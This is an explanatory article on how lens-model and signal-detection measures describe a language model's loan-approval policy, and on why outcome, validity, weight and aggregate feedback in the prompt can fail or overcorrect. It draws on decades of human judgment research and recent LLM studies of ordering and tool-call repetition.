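# Feedback on a language model's decision policy, and how to avoid overcorrection

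## Decision policies and the ways to describe what is wrong with them

A decision policy is the regular way a judge turns the facts of a case into a verdict. The judge may be a person, such as a loan officer or an examiner, or a large language model. A policy can exist without being written down. If, over thousands of verdicts, applicants with late payments regularly fare worse than similar applicants without them, then late payments count against applicants under that judge's policy.

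An imaginary bank has a language model rate requests for personal loans. Its prompt resembles one in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), in which an applicant requests $10,000 over 36 months. The applicant earns $50,000 a year, pays $500 a month on existing debts, has a credit score of 680, has missed no payment in five years and holds $5,000 in savings. In that prompt, the model has to rate the request from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve). The bank's model returns a rating on the same scale and a verdict, approve or reject.

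The bank checks the model on 1,000 past applications that it approved, because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Of these borrowers, 700 repaid and 300 defaulted. The model approves 380 of the 1,000, so its approval rate is 38%. The base rate of an answer is the share of all cases for which that answer is right, which for approval is 70%. The rate gap is the approval rate minus the base rate, or −32 percentage points.

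A rate gap of this size shows that something is wrong with the policy, but doesn't show the cause. The model may give too much weight to late payments, rate the same application differently from one run to the next, or rank applicants well but set too high a bar for approval. Psychologists developed two frameworks that separate such faults, the lens model and signal detection theory. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses both to describe language models as judges.

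### Cues, cue validities and cue weights

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, based the lens model on an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025, *Brunswik's Lens Model*). Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment and later used it to compare forms of feedback (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*).

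A judge cannot directly observe what they have to judge, such as whether an applicant will repay in the future. Instead, the judge has a set of cues, observable facts that may bear on the right verdict. These include income, debts, credit score, late payments, and savings. The judge looks at the applicant through these cues as if through a lens. Cues are fallible because one effect can have several causes and one cause can have several effects. For example, low savings may come from careless spending or from buying a house the month before.

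The model has two sides with the same structure. On the side of the world, each cue has a validity, which is how strongly it is associated with the right answer. On the side of the judge, each cue has a weight, which is how strongly it affects the judge's verdicts. Suppose that in the bank's records, among applicants who are otherwise alike, each late payment goes with a chance of repayment 6 points lower, and each extra $1,000 of savings with a chance 1.5 points higher. The language model's ratings, however, fall by 15 points for each late payment and rise by only 0.5 for each extra $1,000 of savings. Comparing the two sides shows that the language model overweights late payments and underweights savings, which neither side would show alone.

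### Recovering the weights from many verdicts

No single verdict reveals a weight. Policy capturing, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) defines it, estimates cue weights from repeated judgments of objects whose cues vary. The standard tool is regression. One writes the judge's rating as a weighted sum of the cues plus an error term,

Y_s = β_1·X_1 + β_2·X_2 + … + β_k·X_k + ε_s,

where Y_s is the rating, each X is the value of one cue, and each β is the weight of that cue. The computer then finds the weights that bring the sum as close as possible to the ratings actually given. The same procedure with the real outcomes in place of the ratings yields the weights that fit the world.

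In comments that the Brunswik Society collected, *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022), Joe Ward recalls how policy capturing arose at a US Air Force personnel laboratory. The laboratory wanted to assign recruits to jobs so as to maximise their total value to the service, but nobody could state the value of a given person in a given job. The counsellors who made the assignments evidently had some idea of it, so Ward and two colleagues fitted regression models to the counsellors' decisions and used the predictions as the missing values. In the same comments, Tom Stewart explains that policy capturing in the strict sense models only the judge, whereas judgment analysis, the tradition of Brunswik and Hammond, also models the environment. This distinction matters for correction because a bank that knows only its model's weights cannot tell whether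 they are wrong.

When the verdict is yes or no, logistic regression replaces the weighted sum and predicts the probability of a yes. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, fit such regressions to the decisions of language models and of the organisations whose policies the models are supposed to follow. They put all cues on a common scale so that the weights are comparable, and use ridge regression, which penalises large weights to keep the estimates stable.

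Several conditions limit what the captured weights mean. If every applicant in the sample had a credit score near 680, no regression could find the credit score's weight. If income and savings rise and fall together, the usual indices of a cue's importance often disagree. In that situation, *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw regression weight, which is the expected change in the rating per unit of the cue, because it should stay the same when the correlations among the cues change. If late payments count against an applicant only when savings are low, a single weight for late payments describes the policy badly.

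A captured formula also does not describe the process behind the verdicts. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) point out that such models have proved useful in hundreds of studies, even where they do not match the judge's mental operations. Likewise, a formula captured from a language model's ratings predicts how a rating changes when savings change, but does not describe the computation inside the network.

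### The lens model equation

With both regressions in hand, one can split a judge's accuracy into parts. The lens model equation, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, take from work of 1964, reads

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²).

All its terms are correlations:

- r_a, achievement, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the right answers.
- G, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when the judge's weights resemble those that fit the world.
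- R_e, predictability, is the correlation between the right answers and the best weighted sum of the cues. It belongs to the task, and no judge can change it.
- R_s, consistency, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the judge's own captured formula.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions. It differs from zero when the judge draws correctly on something that the formulas omit, such as a remark in the application that nobody coded as a cue, or a non-linear relation.

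Suppose the loan task has R_e = 0.8 and the model has G = 0.9, R_s = 0.7 and C = 0. Then r_a = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. If the model applied the same weights more consistently, raising R_s to 0.95, achievement would rise to about 0.68. If its weights became perfect (G = 1) but R_s stayed at 0.7, achievement would reach only 0.56. The bank would therefore gain more from making this model's ratings more consistent, for instance by averaging several ratings of each application, than from giving it advice about the weights. It could even replace the model with the captured formula, which is perfectly consistent (R_s = 1) and would raise achievement to 0.72. Karelaia and Hogarth report that human judges averaged 0.81 for G and 0.80 for R_s over 259 task settings.

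A low R_s in a language model can come from random variation between runs or from a rule that the model applies consistently but that no weighted sum can express. Submitting the same application several times tells the two apart, since a consistent rule gives the same rating each time.

The equation also does not capture the bank's problem, because subtracting 20 points from every rating leaves a correlation unchanged. A model could have excellent weights, near-perfect consistency and a high r_a, and still reject most of the applicants who would have repaid.

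### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory deals with that blind spot. It grew up around tasks in which a listener reports whether a faint tone was present, but it applies wherever a judge has to tell two kinds of case apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, name the selection of job applicants and medical diagnosis among its uses. The theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence for a yes, and that the judge says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Good applicants produce more evidence on average than bad ones, but the two groups overlap. (The literature calls the threshold the "criterion", a word that lens model research uses for the right answer.)

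An approval is a hit if the applicant goes on to repay and a false alarm if the applicant defaults. The hit rate H is the share of good applicants whom the judge approves, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of bad applicants whom the judge approves. Two quantities follow. Discrimination, written d′, is how well the judge tells the groups apart, wherever the threshold lies. The position of the threshold, written c, is its distance from the midpoint between the groups. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the formulas in their usual form:

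d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½·(z(H) + z(F)).

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to say yes. The table compares the bank's model with a second model on the same 1,000 loans.

| | Hits (of 700) | False alarms (of 300) | Approval rate | Error rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
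| The bank's model | 371 (53%) | 9 (3%) | 38% | 33.8% | 1.96 | +0.90 |
| The second model | 531 (76%) | 169 (56%) | 70% | 33.8% | 0.54 | −0.43 |

Both models make 338 errors. The bank's model separates good applicants from bad ones well but sets its threshold too high. With the same discrimination and a threshold low enough to approve 70% of applicants, it would approve about 627 good applicants and 73 bad ones, and its errors would fall to about 146. The second model has no rate gap, but it barely separates the two groups. A new threshold would hardly help, because even the best one would leave about 294 errors while approving about 947 of the 1,000 applicants. The second model needs better weights, more consistency or better cues.

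Real models show similar contrasts. Dong and colleagues describe two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, that are almost equally accurate at deciding when to call an external tool (0.65 and 0.64, averaged over the two kinds of case). One rarely calls the tool even when it should, and the other calls it on most examples. Accuracy can also differ between people who discriminate equally well. The entry on signal detection in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two imaginary people recognising faces, one correct on 84% of them and the other on 74%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, and the second scores lower only because that person is too ready to say "old" (seen before).

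Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the threshold only if the evidence in both groups follows a normal distribution with the same spread. The value of c reflects every tendency towards one answer, including a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues separate that preference from a true threshold by also asking reversed questions, in which "no" means "act". The bank, for example, could also ask whether it should reject the applicant. Laubrock explains that a negative d′ means bad applicants produce more evidence for approval than good ones, which no shift of the threshold can cause or correct.

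The formulas fail for a judge who approves everybody, because both rates are then 1 and z(1) is infinite. The usual adjustment counts a perfect rate over N cases as 1 − 0.5/N. On the bank's loans, this would give such a judge a d′ of about 0.25, only because the two groups differ in size. The raw counts are therefore a better way to check for a constant answer.

The bank has to decide whether 70% is the right approval rate. The error rate counts a default and a lost customer as equally bad, but a default usually costs a lender more, so a cautious bank might well choose a threshold above the one that closes the rate gap.

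### Kinds of feedback

Feedback can address any of these quantities, depending on its wording. Judgment researchers distinguish three kinds of feedback, and people often give language models a fourth, a summary figure.

| Kind | What it conveys | An example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | The right answer after each case | "You rejected this applicant, who repaid the loan in full." |
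| Validity feedback | How cues relate to the right answer | "Each late payment lowers the chance of repayment by 6 points, and each extra $1,000 of savings raises it by 1.5." |
| Weight feedback | How the judge has been weighting the cues | "Each late payment lowers your rating by 15 points, and each extra $1,000 of savings raises it by 0.5." |
| Aggregate feedback | A summary over many decisions | "You approve 38% of applicants, and the true rate is 70%." |

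Researchers use different names for these kinds of feedback. Karelaia and Hogarth call validity feedback "task information" and reserve "cognitive feedback" for data about the judge's own policy, whereas Holzworth (1999), in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, uses "cognitive feedback" for both. A claim that cognitive feedback works may therefore be about either kind.

Outcome feedback is the most concrete kind and the hardest to interpret. With R_e at 0.8, even a judge with perfect weights is sometimes wrong, so a single surprising repayment may reflect a fault in the policy or just chance. Validity feedback supplies the weights that fit the world, but a judge who does not know its own weights cannot tell how far to change them. Weight feedback describes the present policy but gives no target unless its writer also includes the validities.

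Aggregate feedback gives only the gap between the rates, with no information about individual cases. The bank's model rejects 620 applicants, of whom 329 would have repaid and 291 would not. The figures of 38% and 70% imply that it should approve 320 more applicants, but they don't identify which ones. The figures would also be the same whether the model's threshold is too high or it puts too much weight on late payments.

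### Correction through the prompt

A developer can change a model's policy by further training, which alters its parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. In-context correction instead adds text to the prompt, such as one of the sentences in the table above, and leaves the parameters unchanged. It takes almost no effort, works at once and is easy to undo, but it can go wrong in ways that are not predictable from the added text. Overcorrection is a change in the requested direction that goes past the target or affects cases that needed no change. The extreme form is degenerate compliance, in which the model gives nearly all cases the same verdict whatever their facts. In a credit experiment by Weller and Barkett, for example, one model went from approving 37.5% of applicants to approving 99.5%.

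A bank normally sends each application to the model in a separate API call, and separate calls share no memory. OpenAI's documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request. Both companies can store a conversation on their side, but they still supply the earlier messages to the model again, and OpenAI charges for them as input each time.

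A loan officer who is told she is too strict remembers it the next day, but that feedback affects the model only if it is in the prompt for every later application. Outcome feedback on one case likewise affects later cases only if the bank includes it in their prompts, and a growing file of past cases eventually exceeds the limit on how much text a single request can hold. When the model rates one application per call, it also has no record of how many it has already approved, so it cannot check its own approval rate against a target of 70%.

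## Telling the judge the right answer after each case

The most obvious way to correct a judge is to report what happened. A bank can tell a loan officer that an applicant she rejected later repaid another lender, or put this in its model's prompt. Psychologists have studied this kind of feedback, called outcome feedback, since the 1950s. They use a laboratory task called multiple-cue probability learning, in which people learn from experience how several fallible cues relate to the right answer. Holzworth's bibliography of this research, last revised in 1999, lists 315 publications.

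### The learning task

Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, ran a simple version with 972 students. Each trial had four steps:

1. A screen showed a figure with two cues. It was a square or a triangle, and it consisted of vertical or horizontal bars.
2. The student had three seconds to predict whether a left arrow or a right arrow would follow.
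3. The screen showed the actual arrow for two seconds, with the figure and the prediction still visible.
4. The screen cleared and the next trial began.

Each student completed 300 trials. In one version of the task, one cue had a validity of about 0.6 and the other about 0. If both values of the valid cue appear equally often, a student who always follows it is right on about 80% of trials. Castellan told the students that it was "virtually impossible" to be right every time.

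Other experiments ask the learner to estimate a number. *When Half Right is not Half Bad* (Klayman, 1988) gives the example Y = ⅓A + ⅔B + C + e, where A, B and C are cues and e is a random number. The learner sees the three cues, estimates Y and then learns its true value. The learner has to use that one number per trial to work out which cues matter, how much weight each deserves and the shape of each cue's relation to Y, while e changes the answer by a different amount every time.

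### What a single outcome can teach

Suppose that in the loan task, applicants with no late payments have an 80% chance of repaying, and each late payment lowers that chance by 6 points. A learner starts with exactly these figures. For each applicant, the learner predicts the chance of repayment, sees the outcome (100 for a repayment, 0 for a default) and adjusts the weight of late payments by 5% of the error, multiplied by the number of late payments. This common rule for learning from errors is called the delta rule.

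| Applicant | Late payments | Predicted chance | Outcome | New weight per late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 74% | Repaid | −4.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 71% | Defaulted | −11.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 68% | Repaid | −10.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 60% | Repaid | −6.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 74% | Defaulted | −9.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 70% | Repaid | −8.3 |

The learner began with the correct weight of −6 and ended with one almost 40% too large, even though the outcomes were not unusual. Four of the six applicants repaid, and the true chances imply 4.3 repayments on average. A correct policy would have approved all six, since each was more likely to repay than to default, and two of the approvals would have looked like mistakes.

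Smaller adjustments would reduce the swings, but they would also slow the correction of a wrong weight. Suppose the learner starts at −15, the weight that the bank's language model gives to a late payment. For an applicant with one late payment, the learner then predicts a 65% chance of repayment when the true chance is 74%. A repayment moves the weight 1.75 points towards the truth, and a default moves it 3.25 points away. Over many such applicants, the weight moves an average of 0.45 points per case in the right direction, so one default undoes the expected progress of seven cases. To tell 74% from 65% with a margin of two standard errors, the learner needs about 95 applicants with one late payment, even if the 80% chance for other applicants is already certain.

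### What people learned from outcomes

People learn a good deal from outcomes when the task is easy enough. In an experiment that Holzworth summarises, Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues. The participants' predictions correlated at about 0.73 with the right answers, while the best weighted sum of the cues reached 0.83. Participants weighted the cues at about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, against ideal values of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Their consistency, R_s, was about 0.90, and their predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the ideal ones, which implies that their matching, G, was about 0.94. Inconsistency therefore lowered their accuracy more than wrong weights did.

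Noise makes learning much harder. In Uhl (1966), the cues explained all, two thirds, one third or none of the variance in the right answers. As that share fell, learning over 360 trials declined in proportion. Irrelevant cues also lowered performance in a later experiment by Castellan with 595 students and 400 trials, and practice reduced the effect without removing it.

A change in the task slows learners down too. Twenty-nine nurses ranked three cues correctly within their first 20 trials. After 100 trials the experimenters swapped the weights of the best and worst cues, and the nurses did not rank them correctly again until the third block of 20 trials after the swap. Very long practice can teach people more complicated rules. Over 640 trials, students in Summers, Summers and Karkau (1969) learned non-linear formulas for the age of simulated blood cells, although at first they assumed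 a straight-line relationship.

Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) tested whether outcomes help a learner who has a better source of information. According to Holzworth's summary, 30 undergraduates worked on a probabilistic task and received the outcome after every trial, information about the properties of the task, or both. Outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and made performance worse.

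Thirty students are a small sample, but other experiments suggest a reason for the result. Hammond and Summers (1972) distinguished knowledge of a task from control, the ability to apply that knowledge consistently. These correspond roughly to G and R_s in the lens model equation. Someone who knows the right weights can still let a surprising outcome in the last case influence the next judgment. When Connolly and Miklausich (1973) mixed errors into the outcomes, performance fell, mainly because people applied their knowledge less consistently. Brehmer and Lindberg (1971) found that when outcome feedback stopped, the judgments of 96 high school students became more strongly correlated with the cue.

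If surprising outcomes reduced the consistency of a judge with perfect weights from 0.95 to 0.80, the judge's achievement in the loan task would fall from 0.76 to 0.64.

### Why experience fails to teach

Klayman attributes the difficulty to the fact that each outcome is ambiguous. A surprising outcome may be due to chance, and even when it is due to a wrong rule, it does not show which part of the rule to change. In a noisy task every rule is wrong to some extent, so the learner has to find out where the rule is wrong and how to improve it.

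People make two opposite mistakes with this feedback. Some count every agreement with their rule as support, dismiss every disagreement as bad luck, and rarely ask whether another rule would explain the same cases. A loan officer who does this never notices that she is too strict. Others underestimate chance, so they expect a good rule to succeed almost always and drop it after a few failures. A loan officer who makes this mistake keeps changing her standards.

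The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer, whose articles include "In one word: Not from experience" (1980), explained learning in these tasks as a process of testing rules. Holzworth summarises five experiments with 140 students in which Brehmer (1974) found that people try rules in a fairly fixed order. The easiest rule for them to think of is a straight rising line, where a higher cue value means a higher answer, and the hardest is a U-shaped relation. Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, likewise found that people seemed to adopt a linear strategy in a nonlinear environment.

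Klayman suggests that this preference comes from the way people store outcomes. A direction, such as "more savings, and this one repaid", is the simplest thing to notice. To recognise a curve, the learner must remember how the size of each change depended on the level of the cue. With a U-shaped relation even the direction varies, so the learner may conclude the cue is useless.

People also look for patterns in sequences that have none. Peterson and Ulehla (1965) had 21 people produce the events themselves by throwing a die, so they had no reason to expect a pattern. They chose the more likely answer more consistently than 21 others who saw a prepared sequence.

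Prior knowledge can help people learn from outcomes, because they can use the outcomes to refine a suitable idea they already have. Klayman cites experiments in which people judged more accurately when a cue called "monthly debt" counted against the credit rating, as they would expect. In another experiment, business students predicting a commodity market learned from outcomes that two cues interacted, but only when the cues had meaningful names. Misleading names sometimes made a task at least as hard as one with abstract cues. In other cases people invented an explanation and learned anyway. Some devised elaborate meteorological theories to explain data in which temperatures rose with distance from the equator.

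### Language models that follow the last outcome

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave three language models feedback over 15 rounds of a classic inventory problem, in which the model orders stock before it knows the demand. In the main version, each unit sells for 12 francs, unsold units are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The prompt includes all of this information. The best order covers all demand with probability (price − cost) / price. If each unit costs 3 francs, this probability is 0.75 and the best order is 225 units. At a cost of 9 francs, the probability is 0.25 and the best order is 75 units.

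| | Average order at a cost of 3 (best: 225) | Average order at a cost of 9 (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People, in an experiment of 2000 | 177 | 134 |

All of them ordered too little when stock was cheap and too much when it was expensive. At the higher cost, GPT-4 ordered 100 units more than the best amount, and people ordered 59 more.

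From the second round on, the prompt included the previous order, the actual demand, the profit from that round and the total profit so far. Demand in one round did not help predict demand in the next, and the models already had the full distribution, so the last demand should not have affected the next order. Liu and colleagues looked at the quarter of rounds in which demand had differed most from the order. In one condition, GPT-4o always moved its next order towards the last demand after these rounds, and GPT-4 did so 86% of the time. People did so 17% of the time and left the order unchanged 72% of the time. Random variation would produce some of these moves, because an unusually high order is likely both to exceed demand and to be followed by a lower order, but it could not produce rates as high as the models'.

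Despite this movement, the bias remained. Liu and colleagues measured how the distance from the best order changed per round. With evenly spread demand, the distance grew in five of six combinations of model and cost. In the sixth, LLaMA-8B at the higher cost, it shrank by 0.4 units a round, while the average order was 83 units too high. With two other demand distributions, the distance grew in some cases and shrank in others. It shrank fastest with GPT-4, by 1.9 units a round.

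The three models are several generations old, and a current model may well work out the best order in the first round. The published prompt template also includes only the latest round. If the models did not see the earlier conversation, they could react only to the last demand and had no series of outcomes to average. Even so, they could have solved the problem from the stated distribution. In a version that gave the formula for the best order and set demand between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4o's average orders came within about one unit of the optimum, so it could evidently do the calculation, but outcomes alone did not lead it to do so.

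### Rewards and missing outcomes

In the inventory problem, the reported demand shows what the best order would have been. But often the only feedback is a reward, which measures how well the chosen action turned out, not how the alternatives would have. With in-context learning from rewards, the prompt contains past actions and their rewards, and the model has to infer a better policy from them.

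The bank would be in this position once its model makes real decisions. It would eventually see whether an approved applicant repays or defaults, but it normally wouldn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. At the error rates from its test, the bank could report only nine errors per 1,000 applicants. All nine would be defaults, and each would be a reason to make the policy stricter. The feedback would never include the 329 good applicants whom the model rejects.

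The model might also draw the opposite conclusion from the same record, that it can safely approve more people because 98% of approved applicants repaid. Whether it can depends on the rejected applicants, and the record contains no information about them.

If the model reacts to the defaults by becoming stricter, it approves fewer applicants and receives fewer outcomes. If it rejected everyone, it would receive no outcomes that could correct it. The bank could avoid this by approving a random sample of the applicants the model would reject, but judging by the test data, almost half of those loans would default.

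### Repeating a call that has just failed

Telling a model the outcome can even make the wrong action more likely. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied language model agents that call tools, such as a calendar or an address book, by writing short commands. When a call fails, the surrounding software usually adds the call and its error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue. Unlike a loan default, the error message is reliable feedback, because the call really was wrong.

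Gumaan measured how likely six models were to write a particular wrong call before and after the transcript recorded that the call had failed. The probability rose in all six. The odds of each token (a word or part of a word) in the call grew by a factor of about 2.8 on average. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

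To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that only acknowledged the call. This separates two effects:

total change = effect of having the call in the text + effect of marking it as failed.

Both are changes in the logarithm of the probability of writing the call again. For the largest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, the total was 13.91. The presence of the call accounted for 11.67 of this and the error message for the other 2.24, so the message slightly increased the repetition it should have prevented. Across the models, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second task, in which three of the models repaired faulty programs, the error messages did make them less likely to repeat the failed program, but this effect was far too weak to outweigh the copying.

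Shortening the error message, lengthening it with a hint, and adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls all left the probability of repetition almost unchanged. A second failure of the same call raised it further. Removing the text of the call and leaving only a description of what had gone wrong eliminated most of the effect.

Gumaan then let one model with about 0.5 billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks. With the standard transcript, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. Replacing failed calls with descriptions reduced this repetition rate to 16%, although with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. Deleting the failures raised the rate to 80%, because the model always chose the most likely token and so gave the same answer to the same prompt. Blocking the exact text of failed calls lowered it to 8%. None of these three changes increased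 the share of tasks solved. The instruction not to repeat calls raised that share from 42% to 58% but had no clear effect on repetition.

These models are tiny by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and within a model family the larger ones copied less. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on it because leaving out one model can move that point as low as 20 billion or as high as 79 billion. Other research that Gumaan cites is mixed. Wang and colleagues (2023) found that feedback helps agents overall. Zenkri and Brock (2026), however, found that a robot-like agent solved a mechanical puzzle up to 2.85 times as often when they made its observations worse, because it repeated itself less.

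### Many labelled cases at once

The human experiments presented one case at a time, and Castellan notes that outcome feedback assumes learners can remember enough past trials to use them. A language model does not have this difficulty when the bank puts 100 past applications and their outcomes in one prompt. It can directly compare applicants with and without late payments, and it does not have to revise its policy after each case. If it can run code, it can also fit a regression to the cases, as the researchers did but their subjects could not. Developers use the model's ability to compare cases when they retrieve labelled examples for an LLM grader or choose pairs of cases on either side of a boundary.

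Outcomes are still noisy, so it takes about 95 relevant cases to detect a weight that is wrong by 9 points, and about 380 to detect one that is wrong by 4.5 points. A prompt with 100 assorted applications contains fewer than 95 relevant cases for almost any cue, so a model that adjusts to every outcome in it will still fit its policy partly to chance.

The wording of the cases may matter too. "You rejected this applicant, who repaid the loan in full" repeats the model's wrong verdict, whereas a list of each applicant's facts followed by "repaid" or "defaulted" leaves it out. Gumaan's results favour the second form, but they concern tool calls and programs and may not hold for loan verdicts.

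## What helped human judges more: facts about the task or facts about themselves

A learner who receives only outcomes has to infer the cue validities from them. An experimenter can instead state the validities, and can also tell people how they have been weighting the cues. The bank has the same choice when it corrects its model. It can write "Each late payment lowers the chance of repayment by 6 points" (validity feedback), "Each late payment lowers your rating by 15 points" (weight feedback), or both. In experiments on people, stating the validities has mostly helped more, although several results complicate that conclusion.

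### The first comparisons

Todd and Hammond (1965) gave 72 undergraduates at the University of Colorado a set of cards. The students estimated a number on the back of each card from three cues: the size of a circle, the position of a chord across it and the position of a pointer on its edge. One group received outcome feedback. Another received what Todd and Hammond called lens model feedback, which let the students compare how much they relied on each cue with that cue's validity. A third group received both.

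According to Holzworth, showing judges how their weights compared with the validities helped more than giving them the right answers. Giving them both helped no more than the comparison alone.

Lens model feedback contains both validities and weights, so this experiment could not show which of them helped. In Newton (1965), which Holzworth also summarises, people predicted school grade averages from four cues and never saw the right answers. In five of the conditions, they learned how strongly their predictions correlated with the real averages and received varying amounts of information about the validities, their own weights, or both. According to Holzworth, the three conditions that included the validities produced a significant improvement.

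People can be slow to learn from outcomes even when the outcomes contain no noise. Adelman (1981) compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback (validities, weights or both) and varied how well the content of the task suggested its real structure. When the content gave no hint, people who received cognitive feedback did better than people who received outcomes, even though the cues predicted the answer perfectly. The outcomes were correct and consistent, but people still had to find a rule that fit them.

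### Testing the components apart

Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed this research in 1989 and divided cognitive feedback into three components. Task information corresponds to validity feedback, and cognitive information corresponds to weight feedback. The third component, functional validity information, describes how the judge's policy relates to the task, for example through the correlation between the judge's predictions and the right answers. They concluded that task information appeared to be the component that improved performance.

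A review has to compare experiments that differ in many other ways. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, therefore tested the components within a single experiment. They asked 133 undergraduates to predict how many games major league baseball teams had won. The students returned a week later, received feedback and made the predictions again. Chance decided which of five conditions each student was in:

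- validity feedback only
- weight feedback only
- validity and weight feedback
- validity and weight feedback plus functional validity information
- no feedback

All three groups that received the validities did significantly better than the group without feedback. Their predictions correlated more strongly with the right answers and were closer to them. Students given only weight feedback never did better than those given none, and adding weight feedback to the validities did not improve on the validities alone. Students' ratings of how understandable and helpful the feedback was did not differ between conditions, so the ratings were a poor guide to its effect.

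With about 27 students in each condition, this experiment could reliably detect only large differences. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.77 standard deviations, although data from the first week may have made the experiment's own comparison more sensitive. So weight feedback could have had a moderate effect that the experiment missed.

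A replication with 323 undergraduates reduced this problem. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, used the same task and the same four combinations of feedback, with about 81 students in each. They also varied whether students saw the feedback as text and numbers or as graphs, and in its usual or an extended form. Validity feedback was again necessary for improvement, while the display format and the extended form made little difference. Because every group received some feedback, the study shows that validity feedback helped more than weight feedback alone, but not whether weight feedback alone helped.

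### What weight feedback can add

Castellan argues that weight feedback alone should do little because, without the validities, people have no target to compare their weights with. Validity feedback supplies that target, and a judge can use it in two ways. She can replace her old policy with the stated weights, which doesn't require knowing what the old policy was, or she can adjust the old policy, which requires knowing how far it is from the target. A student with no settled opinion about baseball statistics can easily adopt new weights. An experienced loan officer may find it easier to adjust her existing policy, which requires knowing both her own weights and the right ones.

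This difference could explain why weight feedback did help in the experiment reported in *To thy own self be true* (Youmans and Stone, 2005). Participants judged the incomes of respondents to the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, then received feedback and repeated the judgments. Weight feedback had little effect alone, but combining it with the validities improved accuracy more than any other condition did. Most people already have opinions about who earns how much, so these participants may have had a policy to adjust, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

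Validity feedback alone also made the judgments more accurate, and Youmans and Stone traced most of the improvement to two changes. The participants applied their policies more consistently, and their judgments varied less from one person to the next. To see why less variation can help, one can split the mean squared error (MSE) of a set of judgments into three parts:

MSE = (M_s − M_e)² + (S_s − S_e)² + 2·S_s·S_e·(1 − r_a).

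M_s and S_s are the average and standard deviation of the judgments, M_e and S_e are those of the right answers, and r_a is the correlation between the judgments and the right answers. The first part grows when the judgments are too high or too low on average, the second when they are spread too widely or too narrowly, and the third when they correlate poorly with the right answers. The spread of the judgments also affects the third part.

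Suppose real incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, and someone's estimates have the right average and the same standard deviation but correlate with the real incomes at only 0.5. The typical error (the square root of the MSE) is then $20,000. If this person moves every estimate halfway towards the average, the correlation stays at 0.5 but the typical error falls to about $17,300. Knowing that the available facts predict income only weakly is therefore a good reason for people to make less extreme estimates.

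The bank's model could improve in the same way if the bank used the ratings as probabilities. Its ranking of applicants would not improve, because moving all ratings towards the average leaves their order unchanged.

### Feedback without a direction

In the experiments that favour validity feedback, people usually estimated a number. Castellan's 972 students instead predicted a left or right arrow from the shape of a figure and the direction of its bars, and extra feedback did not help them.

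Students saw the correct arrow after every trial, and most also received a five-second message every 10 or 20 trials. Depending on the group, the message listed the validities of the two cues, the student's own weights, both, or the percentage of correct predictions. It covered the last 10 or 20 trials, all trials so far, or both. In one version of the task only the direction of the bars was useful, and in the other the shape was also moderately useful. The best strategy in both versions was to follow the bars every time.

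The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last 100 of the 300 trials. Each row with extra feedback shows the average for three groups, which received that feedback for different periods.

| Extra feedback | One useful cue | Two useful cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 71.1% |
| Cue validities | 74.4% | 69.0% |
| The student's own weights | 73.8% | 70.4% |
| Validities and own weights | 72.2% | 68.6% |
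| Percentage correct | 74.4% | 70.6% |
| Always following the best cue | 82% | 80% |

Castellan concluded that no kind of extra feedback improved performance, and that every kind except the percentage correct made it worse. The harm was modest and appeared in how the students responded to each combination of cues, mainly in the first 200 trials. The percentage of correct predictions did not differ systematically between the kinds of feedback. When one cue was useless, however, frequent reports of the validities helped students learn faster at the start. Castellan advised reminding people when a cue is irrelevant and otherwise relying on outcomes.

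One fault of these messages was that they left out the direction of the cues. A student could read that the orientation of the bars had a weight of 0.6, but not whether vertical bars went with the left arrow or the right one. Students had to work that out from the outcomes, and it was most of what they had to learn.

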